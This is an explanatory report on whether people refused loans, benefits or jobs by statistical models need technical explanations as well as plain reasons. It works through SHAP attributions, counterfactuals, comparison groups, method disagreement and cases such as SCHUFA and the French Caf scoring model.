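# Whether people need a technical explanation of an AI model as well as plain reasons for its decision

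## Two kinds of explanation and what each is for

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use statistical models to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a policy, an interview or a benefit. They can explain a refusal in two ways. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because a model gave her a low score. It can tell her that it did so mainly because she took out her only credit card four months ago and has just moved house. Or it can send her the formula that turned her data into a score, the minimum score the bank accepts, a description of the past loans the developers used to derive the formula, and its error rates on loans they held back for testing.

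The letter is a lay explanation, which describes one decision in plain language and covers the data used, the main reasons, or what would have changed the result. The bundle of documents is a technical explanation, which describes the model itself, covering its formula or parameters, its training and testing, or the computation inside it. The woman is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The bank is the deciding organisation, a term that also covers employers, agencies and any company that supplies a score someone else uses to make a decision.

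A lay explanation can include more than a list of reasons. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, also advises organisations to name the sources of the data, show how a statistical result applies to the person's circumstances, and give a contact for human review. In insurance, the explanation can be quite simple. The IAIS's *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the international association of insurance supervisors, gives the example of a policyholder who asks about a premium and gets a breakdown of the main factors, such as age, driving history and location. It lists more for auditors and supervisors: how the insurer collected and processed the data, how much each input matters to the model, and why the developers made their technical choices.

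On these definitions, an explanation is technical because of its subject, so a bank can give a technical explanation of its whole model in simple words. The usual term, explainability, covers both kinds of explanation. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, found no commonly agreed definition of it among financial authorities. US agencies focus on the model and define explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD's principles define it as enabling affected people to understand how a system arrived at an outcome, which is about the person.

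### What there is to explain

A model here is a formula or program that turns facts about a person, called features, into a number, such as a score or a probability. Features might include income or the number of recent house moves. Developers seldom choose the weight of each feature by hand. They usually train the model, using a computer procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs fit past cases with known results. The organisation making the decision then sets a threshold, and people on the wrong side of it get a refusal, a higher price or a closer look.

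Some models are simple enough to write on a sheet of paper. SCHUFA, the German credit agency, now computes its score by adding up points for twelve criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999. SCHUFA's *Age of the oldest credit card* sets out one criterion in full, worth between 0 and 81 points. A card less than six months old earns 0 points, and after six months it earns 14. The points then rise each year from 23 to 59, reach 74 at ten years and stop at 81 at fifteen. Someone with no credit card gets 24. So a person who takes out a first card loses 24 points at once, and a year later is still one point below where she started. Anyone can work this out from the table, and SCHUFA promises that people will be able to calculate their own score without statistical expertise. They cannot calculate the bank's decision, though, because banks combine the score with other data.

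Here the technical explanation is unusually easy to read, nearly as easy as a lay one. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook on interpreting machine learning, separates models that are interpretable by design, such as a short decision tree or a regression with few features, from models that people can interpret only by applying separate methods after training. A neural network is in the second group. It multiplies the input by learned weights in layer after layer, and one prediction can take millions of multiplications, too many for a person to follow. Even if the deciding organisation handed over every weight, the decision subject would not understand the decision any better. Plain reasons for such a model's output have to come from an additional method, such as one that estimates how much each feature contributed to the output or one that searches for a different input that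 would have changed it.

The border is not sharp. Molnar would call only the very simplest models "entirely interpretable", if any. A reader can look up each weight in a regression with hundreds of features, but nobody can keep them all in mind at once. The chapter also distinguishes local methods, which explain one prediction, from global methods, which describe how the model behaves on average. The two explanations can differ for a given person. For example, income may be the most important feature across all applicants but have played no part in this woman's refusal.

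*Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026*, which France's family benefits agencies (Caf) published in January 2026, is a good example of a full technical explanation of a model in public use. The model ranks households by the risk that they have been overpaid. Inspectors use the ranking, along with other information, to choose which files to check. The model does not refuse anyone a benefit. The developers trained it on 12,000 files that the agency had checked at random, and set it to predict overpayments that totalled at least 600 euros and had run for at least six months. They found such overpayments in 18% of the files in the sample.

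The agency chose a type of model called logistic regression, saying that people can understand it. If *p* is the probability that a household has such an overpayment, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each feature multiplies those odds by a fixed number. In the version for the period before the state began to pre-fill income declarations, which has 17 features, the number is 1.5 if a child in the household is a student, 2.7 if the household draws more than 250 euros a month of in-work benefit, and 0.3 if a guardian manages the file. A household with both the student and the large in-work benefit therefore has 1.5 × 2.7, or about four times, the odds of an otherwise identical household with neither. A second version, for the period since pre-filling, has 11 features. Next to the numbers, the agency gives its guess at the reason, for example that a guardian helps with the paperwork, so there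 are fewer mistakes. It also explains why it left out sex, nationality and address. It lists the measures it plans to use to track the model's performance but gives no accuracy figures, so even a document this detailed lacks part of what the bank's bundle contained.

### Recourse, contesting and justification

Whether an explanation is useful depends on what the reader wants to do with it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) sorts the purposes of an explanation into recourse, contesting and justification.

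Recourse means that an individual learns what to change to get a better decision next time. One example is a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her an interview. The advice is useful only if she can act on it, so it doesn't help her to learn that she would have got the interview if she were three years younger. Recourse also presupposes a fairly friendly setting, in which the applicant accepts that the decision was sound and that the advice matches what the model computes, and asks only how to do better.

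Contesting a decision means demanding that the organisation responsible review or revoke it. It too concerns one person, but the decision has already been made and the setting is adversarial. The decision subject suspects a mistake and has to find it herself, while the organisation may well prefer that she didn't. Huang and Grote require evidence good enough to trigger a review, which is a lower bar than evidence good enough to overturn the result. They include information as well as explanation, because what she needs may have little to do with how the model works. A copy of her file showing the wrong income could be enough, as could learning that the model was very uncertain about her case. For simplicity, they assume that the machine decides alone. Where an official makes the final decision, she would also have to find out how the official interpreted the score.

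Huang and Grote think a single reason, however well chosen, mostly cannot serve both recourse and contesting. Advice for next time has to concern features that people can change, while a complaint of discrimination typically concerns race, sex or age, which they cannot change, or not easily. A bank that tells the woman about her credit card may have helped her next application, but it has not told her whether her age also counted against her.

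Justification means showing that using the model at all is defensible for everyone to whom the organisation applies it. It is not tied to any single decision, past or future. It requires evidence that the model is reliable, which developers establish from its track record on test cases. It also has a moral part, which covers whether the model is fair, whether its features are legitimate, and whether its target is the right thing to predict. The burden of proof also moves to developers and deciding organisations. Huang and Grote do not expect ordinary decision subjects to check the statistics. On their account, experts produce the evidence, and the public is entitled to assurance that it exists and meets proper standards.

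The French benefits model shows that the reasons for an individual decision can leave out whether the model's design is justified. Its developers trained it to find only overpayments, although a quarter of the money that checks put right is money the agency owed to households. The Caf document defends this choice with an estimate that 60% of overpayments are still uncorrected after two years, against 10% of underpayments. Whether or not that is a good argument, a household could receive an accurate account of why its file ranked high (a student son, a large in-work benefit) and never learn that the developers had made a choice it might dispute.

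Campaigners are contesting the French scoring as a whole, so no individual household's score would settle the dispute. In October 2024 they brought a case before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) accuses the national agency of deliberately targeting the most disadvantaged. The group reports that the French ombudsman confirmed the discrimination in an opinion to the court. It welcomed the release of the current model's source code on 15 January 2026, which the agency had previously refused. The Caf document concedes that the model picks out poorer households more than richer ones, but calls this unavoidable where benefits depend on income and says random selection would lead to more checks on households with no income at all.

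Huang and Grote acknowledge that their scheme is not exhaustive, and they note the philosopher Dishaw's opposing view that justifying an algorithmic decision requires giving the reasons for that particular decision. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI. They use "contestation" more widely, to include groups who join forces against an entire system. This report treats such group efforts as disputes over justification. Describing how a system works does not by itself establish that a decision is "correct, accurate, and legit", as one of the experts put it. A technical explanation can be evidence in an argument about whether a decision is justified, but it does not replace that argument.

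Real complaints tend to mix these purposes. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, collects cases that advice centres recorded between March and May 2026, after SCHUFA had introduced the new score with its simple points. One man could not tell which factors had lowered his rating or how to raise it. Another wanted SCHUFA to correct the age of his address, and SCHUFA asked for a registration certificate that he would have to pay for. A third asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" He wanted a justification, which the table of points cannot provide, however easy it is to add up. vzbv selected these cases because they were striking and warns that they do not show how common such complaints are.

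### Who receives the explanation

The decision subject is only one of the people who might read an explanation, and often not the one best placed to use it. The possible recipients are:

- the decision subject, who may have any of the three purposes, or all of them at once;
- an adviser, such as a lawyer, a consumer organisation or the case worker whom Huang and Grote propose, who would know the law, the statistics and the field, and would help the decision subject work out what to ask;
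- staff who use the system, such as loan officers and benefits inspectors, who have to weigh the score and, as the ICO points out, pass on its meaning to the person affected;
- auditors inside or outside the organisation, along with the independent model validators whom Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe in banks, and the board that answers for the model;
- a regulator or supervisor, who has to judge whether the organisation is following the rules across all its decisions;
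- a court or an ombudsman, who may have to rule on one refusal or, as in the French case, on the scoring system as a whole.

These readers differ in what they know and in what they can demand. An insurer may have good reason to keep the details of its fraud detection from customers, as the IAIS paper allows, but its supervisor still needs enough technical information to carry out a review.

So whether people need a technical explanation depends on who they are, what they want it for, and what they already have. "Need" should mean that the purpose fails without the explanation, not just that someone would find it interesting. It is easy to forget what people already have. The woman at the bank might have the letter, a copy of her data and the right to a human review. She would then need the formula only if her next application, or a complaint about this one, would fail without it. Her lawyer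 might have all three and still be unable to tell whether the letter gave the real reasons. A regulator might have the error rates and want to know whether the weights would reveal anything more.

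## How plain reasons are made from a model, and what they leave out

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a model that has three features:

score = −0.5 + 0.04 × income − 2 × debt ratio − 0.6 × recent move

Income is measured in thousands a year, and the debt ratio is the share of income that goes toward repaying debt. The last feature is 1 if the applicant moved house in the past year and 0 if not. The bank approves every application that scores 0 or above. One applicant earns 30,000 a year, has a debt ratio of 0.5 and has just moved. Her score is −0.5 + 1.2 − 1.0 − 0.6 = −0.9, so the bank turns her down.

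The model is fictional and much simpler than most real ones, but its whole formula fits on one line, so a reader can check any plain reason against it. The bank has two main ways to produce such a reason. It can give a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a different input that would have changed the decision. Or it can use feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in the applicant's score, and then name the features with the largest numbers.

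### Reasons that state what would have changed the result

The applicant's score is 0.9 short of the threshold. Every extra thousand of income adds 0.04, so she would have needed 0.9 / 0.04 = 22.5 thousand more, for an income of 52,500. Alternatively, her debt ratio would have had to fall by 0.9 / 2 = 0.45, to 0.05. If she had not moved, her score would have been −0.3, and she would still have been refused.

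She could also have passed by changing two things at once. If she had not moved, an income of 37,500 or a debt ratio of 0.35 would have been enough. Even with the move, she could have passed with an income of 40,000 and a debt ratio of 0.25. Infinitely many other combinations would also have worked, but a letter has room for only one or two.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations give people a statement of this kind for every automated decision, favourable or not. Ideally it describes the smallest change that would have produced the other result, with everything else held constant. In a complex model nobody can find that change by simple division, so a computer searches for it. The search leaves the model's weights alone and varies the applicant's data, looking for the made-up applicant x′ for whom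 this sum is smallest:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant, f(x′) is the model's score for the made-up one, and y′ is the score the real applicant needs. The first term is large when f(x′) is far from y′, and the second is large when the made-up applicant differs a lot from the real one. The procedure keeps raising λ, the weight on the first term, until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The main attraction is that the applicant never has to understand f, since even the small neural network in their first experiment had 941 weights.

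The result depends on how the bank measures the distance d. Income and debt ratios come in different units, so the bank has to decide how large a change in income counts as much as a change of 0.1 in the debt ratio. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the amount the feature typically varies in the data, then adding the results. If incomes typically vary by 10,000 and debt ratios by 0.15, raising the applicant's income to 52,500 gives a distance of 22,500 / 10,000 = 2.25, while cutting her debt ratio to 0.05 gives 0.45 / 0.15 = 3, so the letter is about income. At another bank with the same formula, where debt ratios vary by 0.25, the distance for the debt ratio falls to 1.8, and the letter is about debt. If the first bank squares the changes before adding them, the search changes both features and returns an income of 44,400 with a debt ratio of about 0.34.

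Wachter and colleagues found that theDISTANCE measure affected their results when they tested a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They looked for the smallest change that would have given each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, a measure that ignored the difference in units produced a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends around 4. The measure they recommend left the student's grades unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9. They do not claim that any one measure is right for every case, and they think several different counterfactuals will often be more informative than the single closest one.

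*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates counterfactual explanations that give sufficient reasons from those that give necessary ones, and finds that nearly all existing tools produce the sufficient kind. In the ordinary sense of the words, an income of 52,500 is sufficient for the applicant to get the loan but not necessary, because a lower debt ratio would also have got her the loan. If the letter mentions only income, she could easily conclude that only a higher income would have worked.

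### Reasons that rank the features

SHAP, the best-known method of feature attribution, uses an idea that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint result among the players of a game. SHAP treats the features as the players. The procedure starts from the model's average score for some comparison group. It then swaps in the applicant's values, one feature at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in the score. That change can depend on which features went in earlier, so the procedure averages it over every possible order, of which there are six for three features.

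In symbols, v(S) is the average score when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and the other features have values from the comparison group. The Shapley value of a feature is the average of v(S with the feature) − v(S) over all orders in which the features can be added, where S is the set of features added before it. The comparison group is needed because the model can't produce a score unless every feature has a value. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a loan example. To see what an applicant's payment history adds without her savings, the software has to fill in other people's savings.

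In a linear model like the bank's, with features that are independent of one another, the order makes no difference. Swapping in the applicant's income always changes the score by 0.04 times the gap between her income and the average. So each feature's contribution is

coefficient × (applicant's value − average value)

If the bank's applicants have an average income of 40 and an average debt ratio of 0.3, and 20% of them moved recently, then the applicant's income contributes 0.04 × (30 − 40) = −0.4, her debt ratio −2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = −0.4, and her move −0.6 × (1 − 0.2) = −0.48. These add up to −1.28, the difference between her score of −0.9 and the average of 0.38. Her move contributes the most, so the bank gives it as the main reason in its letter.

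But the bank could just as well compare her with the people it approved, or only with those who narrowly passed. With made-up averages for these groups, the contributions are:

| Comparison group | Average income, debt ratio, share who moved | Income | Debt ratio | Recent move | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40, 0.3, 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.48 | Recent move |
| Approved applicants | 50, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.80 | −0.60 | −0.54 | Income |
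| Applicants who narrowly passed | 35, 0.25, 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.50 | −0.30 | Debt ratio |

The applicant, the formula and the refusal are the same in every row, yet each feature ranks first in one row. When she is compared with approved applicants, the move ranks last. If the letter gives a main reason without naming the comparison group, she cannot know which of these calculations produced it.

US rules let the lender choose the method. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, covers credit refusal notices in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. It accepts a comparison with all applicants, a comparison with those at or slightly above the pass mark, or any other method that gives substantially similar results. For a linear model, the calculation it describes gives the same result as SHAP. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas,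 Selbst and Raghavan (2019) trace this passage to 1985 and add that it is unclear whether firms use either comparison.

The effect also shows up in a more realistic model. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, trained a model made of many decision trees on simulated credit records. One declined applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of her available credit. When she was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the late payment made up the largest part of the gap. When she was compared with narrow passers whose payment histories were more like hers, and who used 27% of their credit on average, credit use made up the largest part. Both breakdowns add up correctly, and the Shapley calculation does not determine which group the lender should use.

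*RelShap* (2026) gives less weight to the choice of reference data, treating its effect as negligible as long as the samples come from the same distribution. That is reasonable for two random samples of the same applicants. It doesn't help with the bank's choice of reference data, because approved applicants differ systematically from applicants in general in the ways that led the bank to approve them.

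People naturally take "main reason" to mean the thing that lost them the loan, but the ranking does not measure that. Her move ranks first when she is compared with all applicants, yet the bank would have refused her without it. When she is compared with approved applicants, income ranks first, but with their average income of 50,000 she would still have scored −0.1. The counterfactual gives her one way to pass but leaves out the move, which accounts for 0.6 of the 0.9 she was short. The bank could fix much of this in plain words: "Compared with all our applicants, your recent move lowered your score most. Without it, we would still have refused the loan."

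### What gets harder in complex models

In the bank's formula, a recent move lowers any applicant's score by 0.6. More complex models usually contain interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose the bank subtracts the 0.6 only from people who have moved recently and also have a debt ratio above 0.4. The applicant meets both conditions, so her score is still −0.9. Compare her with a single typical applicant, who earns 40,000, has a debt ratio of 0.3 and has not moved. If the procedure swaps in her move before her debt ratio, the move changes nothing, and the procedure attributes the whole 0.6 to the debt ratio. If it swaps in the debt ratio first, it attributes the 0.6 to the move. SHAP averages over the orders, so it attributes half of the 0.6 to each feature.

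Her contributions are then −0.4 for income, −0.7 for the debt ratio and −0.3 for the move. These add up correctly, but she cannot tell from them that the move would not have counted against her if she'd had less debt, or that a debt ratio of 0.35 would now be enough to get the loan.

An interaction can even reverse a feature's effect. Sudjianto and Burakov built such a reversal into their simulation. For most people, using more of their available credit raises the risk of default. But for people with a credit history shorter than about three years and no payment more than 60 days late, using a little more lowers the risk, as long as they use little to begin with. Someone in that group who gets "credit use" as a reason can't tell from it whether to use more or less. US lenders don't have to tell her, because the CFPB's commentary allows them to name a factor without describing how or why it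 counted against the applicant.

Features also overlap. Suppose the bank stores both "recent move" and "address less than a year old", which carry the same information, and training splits the 0.6 evenly between them. Every applicant gets the same score as before. But when the comparison is with all applicants, each entry now contributes only −0.24, so the move falls from the top of the list to the bottom because of how the bank stores its data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a related effect, in which age can look much less important for the same person when developers group ages into ranges, a routine step.

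One remedy is to treat related features as a block. Sudjianto and Burakov do this with card balance, credit limit and the share of credit in use, because the share is the balance divided by the limit. This makes the reason less specific, since a large number for the block does not show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

### Methods that disagree

SHAP is one of many feature attribution methods, and they do not all measure the same thing. Some measure how steeply the score changes as each feature changes. For the bank's formula, that gives 2 for the debt ratio, 0.6 for the move and 0.04 for income, so the debt ratio would be the main reason for every applicant, including those with hardly any debt. Another method, LIME, fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs for slightly altered versions of the applicant's data, and reports the simple model's weights.

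Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, 21 of whom had seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The team then tested six methods on models for tabular data, text and images. One model was a neural network that predicted from seven features whether COMPAS, an algorithm that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, had rated a defendant as high or low risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, there were several defendants for whom the features one method ranked high tended to be those the other ranked low.

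Disagreement was at least as strong for the neural networks as for logistic regression, and it was stronger on the credit data, which had twenty features, than on the defendant data, which had seven. Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

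More recent work finds that a single method can give different reasons for the same decision. Computing exact Shapley values takes too long for most models, so the software usually compares the person with a random sample of people. Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP five times on the same trained model and the same person, each time with a fresh sample of 100 people, a size common in SHAP's own tutorials. In one example, a model refused a loan with high confidence. The top three reasons were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan in one run, and savings, the checking account and credit history in another.

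That example is striking, and the results vary a lot with the data. On a large credit dataset with one type of neural network, the top feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. On two much smaller datasets, the feature that usually came first did so in about 96% of runs. The contributions barely changed in any of these tests, but a tiny change is enough to reorder features that are almost tied. The fictional applicant has such a near tie, since her move contributes −0.48 and her income −0.4 when she is compared with all applicants. If the random sample had an average income of 42.5 instead of 40, income would contribute −0.5 and replace the move as the main reason.

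Better sampling reduced the 42.9% to 32.0%. Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the sample with a small set of typical profiles, which made the runs far more consistent. However, the resulting top three often differed from the top three calculated from all the training data, so an organisation can get the same reasons every time without getting those a fuller calculation would give. The researchers recommend running the method several times and reporting how much the ranking varies.

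There is also some evidence that the top of the list is stable. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared 100 models of credit card default and ranked the features by their overall importance in each. The amount of credit a customer had came first in 96 models and second in the other four. Features in the middle were much less stable, and one ranked anywhere from 15th to 61st. However, these rankings measure importance across all customers, not for a single refusal.

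### A ranking of methods against the AI Act

An organisation still has to pick an explanation method. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, ranked ten methods by how well they suit the explanation duties in the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law with special rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring. They considered Article 86 (explanations for people affected by a decision), Articles 13 and 14 (information for the organisations and staff who use a system) and Article 11 (technical documentation).

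The team's legal expert identified the properties each duty requires. One is faithfulness, meaning how closely the explanation matches what the model computed. Another is robustness, meaning that the explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly and is hard for outsiders to manipulate. The right complexity depends on the reader, with few features for the affected person and full detail for the technical file. The team then gave each method 1 to 5 points per property, based on published research. ChatGPT produced the initial estimates, and the researchers changed all of them. The final score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to properties that the Act firmly requires.

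SHAP scored highest for all three duties, with 0.80 for Article 86, 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14, and 0.76 for Article 11. The runners-up for Article 86 were Anchors (0.68), which produces short if-then rules, and RuleSHAP (0.67), which combines rules with SHAP. DiCE, a tool that generates counterfactuals, also scores 0.67 under their formula. It gets high marks for short explanations without false reasons, but the lowest possible mark for stability because its answers change from run to run. It is excluded for Article 11 because it explains only individual decisions.

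Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove that a method complies with the law, and that the scores only make sense relative to the other methods they tested. The order held when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the points. SHAP's 5 out of 5 for avoiding false and missing reasons assumes exact calculation. Its 4 for stability looks generous given the reruns by Hwang and colleagues, at least for the approximate versions that many organisations use. The scoring does not cover whether the person learns which comparison group the organisation chose, though changing that group alone put three different reasons first for the fictional applicant. The ranking can help a bank choose its software, but it can't show whether the resulting letter gives the applicant enough information.

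### Hidden assumptions, and what a partial reason is still good for

A reason can be accurate and stable and still be poor advice. Barocas and colleagues argue that counterfactuals and ranked reasons both rest on assumptions that organisations seldom state or justify. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. They describe a borrower who is told he needs a higher income by a lender that also considers time in the current job. If he moves to a better-paid job, his time in the job goes back to zero and the lender may reject him again. If he waits for a raise, his time in the job also increases, so he needs less extra income than the lender told him.

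The fictional applicant has the same problem. If she follows the advice to earn 52,500 by taking a job in another town, her move will count as recent for another year. If she stays where she is, her score will rise to −0.3 with time alone, and an income of 37,500 will then be enough. A letter that gives only the 52,500 figure is accurate for the day the bank refused her, but it leaves out the easiest route to approval.

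The distance measure also assumes that changes are equally hard if they are equally unusual in the data. A year in a job might be equivalent to 5,000 dollars of income in one lender's data and 10,000 in a competitor's. Neither figure reflects how hard either change would be for a particular applicant. The lender also doesn't know what else depends on the same feature. For example, someone who stays in a job to improve their credit score may give up better health insurance elsewhere.

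Barocas and colleagues also object that the advice assumes the model is simple and unchanging. Lenders regularly retrain their models, so the requirements can change while the applicant is working to meet them. A model might also favour people with two to four years in a job and mark down those with five or more, so she could stay in her job too long. And credit decisions are rarely just yes or no. If the letter tells her how to qualify for a loan at a high interest rate, it may not tell her how to get a cheap one.

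In their view, this means the lender has to decide for the applicant which features are worth her attention, which also gives it a chance to serve its own interests. To choose well, it would need to know about her health, family and plans, and most people would not want a bank to collect that information.

Defenders of counterfactuals reply that a partial reason can still be useful. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores how features affect one another in real life, but they consider this acceptable because one important use is to check the data for mistakes. If the letter says the applicant would have got the loan with an income of 52,500, and she already earns 55,000, she knows something is wrong without needing a theory of how incomes rise. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues have also proposed treating a counterfactual as a promise, so that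 a lender would have to grant the loan to anyone who makes the recommended change, even if it has since retrained the model. Huang and Grote add that these explanations are easy to produce for any type of model and easy to follow. They cite psychological research that children between the ages of five and twelve learn to reason about how the past could have gone differently.

Barocas and colleagues accept part of this. They write that someone who would find the complete model overwhelming may well prefer a counterfactual, even if she has to give the lender more information to get a good one. At a minimum, they want organisations to disclose how they generate their explanations. This is a modest demand, since it does not require the bank to publish its formula. A few plain sentences could supply most of what the applicant's letter leaves out: whom the bank compared her with, how far short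 she would still be if the main reason no longer applied, and what she must not change in the meantime.

Another remedy is to give her several counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, but Barocas and colleagues point out that this can reveal enough to reconstruct the model. In the fictional case, three statements are enough. The bank tells her that it would have approved her at exactly 52,500 or at a debt ratio of exactly 0.05, with nothing else changed in either case, or at exactly 37,500 without the move. If she knows that the model is a weighted sum of these three features, she can solve three equations and work out whether the bank would approve any other applicant.

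## Whether plain reasons can be checked without access to the model

Suppose the bank tells the fictional applicant that it would have approved her with an income of 45,000. She spends two years working up to that salary. With the formula, she could have checked the claim in a minute. An income of 45, with nothing else changed, gives a score of −0.5 + 0.04 × 45 − 2 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.3, so the bank would still refuse her.

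The strongest argument for giving people a technical explanation is that plain reasons are useful only if they are true, and someone who has only the reasons usually can't tell whether they are. Better wording doesn't help, because the incorrect figure of 45,000 is just as easy to understand as the correct figure of 52,500. Some mistakes are easier to notice. In one Austrian case, a credit agency's information about a score contradicted itself. The applicant would also notice a mistake that conflicted with something she already knew, but the figure of 45,000 doesn't.

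### Approximate, false and selective reasons

The wrong figure may be an honest mistake. If the model is complex, the bank's software may work out the reasons from a simpler copy, fitted to behave much like the model for people similar to the applicant. If the copy adds 0.06 for each extra thousand of income and the real model adds 0.04, she appears to need only 0.9 / 0.06 = 15 thousand more, so the bank writes 45,000. The bank could have caught the mistake by running the made-up applicant through the real model before sending the letter.

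A bank might also give a reason it knows is false. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) describes a company that screens job applications and wants to look fair. The company controls both the model and the software that explains it, and earlier research has shown that a company can make such explanations misleading. An applicant who receives a false reason can't tell from its wording whether the error was deliberate.

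A true reason can mislead too. The bank could correctly tell the applicant either that she needed an income of 52,500 or that she needed a debt ratio of 0.05, and it can choose the reason that suits it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, warn about this kind of selection. Huang and Grote give the example of Kenji, a rejected job applicant whom the employer would have hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. If the employer mentions only the experience, Kenji gets a true reason and usable advice but never learns that he has grounds for a complaint.

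Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want explanations to aim at understanding rather than advice. Huang and Grote doubt that such explanations are enough for contesting a decision. They argue that Kenji should be able to contest his rejection if his race made the difference, even if it wasn't the main reason. That seems right, so even a sincere account of the main reason can leave out the fact he needs to contest the decision.

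If the applicant has the formula, she can catch an approximate or false figure by recalculating it. Recalculating doesn't expose a selective reason, so she also has to look for what the bank left out. This is easy with three features, because she can see that age is not one of them. With hundreds of features, some of which may stand in for age or race, she would have to know what to look for.

### When the bank and the applicant want different things

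*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that a bank explaining a refusal has a motive to choose reasons that are hard to contest, because the applicant may use the explanation against it. The available explanation methods give the bank many reasons to choose from. Developers who use explanations to find bugs in their own model don't have this motive, since they would gain nothing by misleading themselves.

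In experiments on a German credit dataset with 20 features, researchers found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. When they generated counterfactuals for a typical person from one model, fewer than half also worked for a second model that had made the same decision. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same model after training on random labels. So an orderly list of reasons is weak evidence that a model has learned real patterns in the data.

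Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision, which makes explanations of the decision hard to contest. Their argument is persuasive for rankings of reasons, since whether "your move counted most" is true depends on the comparison group. It is less persuasive for a specific counterfactual, because whether the bank would have approved the applicant at 45,000 has a definite answer, even if many other changes would also have led to approval.

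Reasons that nobody can check may also do harm by convincing people. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: better decisions, due process, respect for people as agents, and greater authority for the decision maker. They argue that explanations of AI decisions serve only the decision maker's authority well. A judge who must write down reasons has to think harder about the case, but a model produces the same score whether or not anyone explains it. This argument goes slightly too far, because people at the bank choose the model, and they might avoid indefensible features if they had to name them. But that only works if the bank has to name the features it really uses.

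### What a faithful explanation still can't show

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that even if the applicant knew the explanation was faithful, the common explanation methods couldn't show that the decision about her was wrong. In their account, a decision is wrong if it fails the organisation's own standard. If the bank wants to lend to everyone whose chance of repaying, given the facts it considers, is above some level, a refusal is wrong when the applicant's true chance is above that level but the model's estimate is below it.

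People tend to look for such errors by comparing an explanation with common sense. The applicant might learn that someone almost identical who earned 100 more a year would have got the loan. If the two deserve the same decision, the bank has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake might be the other person's approval rather than the applicant's rejection.

She might instead learn from a feature attribution method such as LIME that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. If that is backwards, the model's estimates are wrong for some inputs close to hers, but perhaps not by enough to change any decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for Anchors, the method that gives if-then rules. They add that common sense is often wrong too. For instance, very high incomes can go with irregular cash flow and a lower chance of repayment. And since most models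 make some errors, finding one for inputs close to hers is weak evidence about her own case.

This also weakens the case for publishing the formula. The applicant can use it to confirm that she scored −0.9, but not to find out whether someone like her would have repaid. The formula contains none of the three kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues say could justify reversing a decision: conflicting predictions about her from equally well-supported models, wrong data in her file, and relevant facts that the model didn't use.

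Their result doesn't cover ethical objections, so Kenji could still use the counterfactual about his race. It also concerns what would justify overturning a decision, while Huang and Grote require only enough to trigger a review. An error close to the applicant's case might be enough for that.

A faithful reason may also reveal little about the rest of the model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start from all the models that the bank might be using, as far as the applicant knows. Her refusal rules out the models that would have approved her, and the explanation rules out those that don't fit it. The paper calls the explanation informative if it reduces the number of possible patterns of decisions about other people, or about her with different data.

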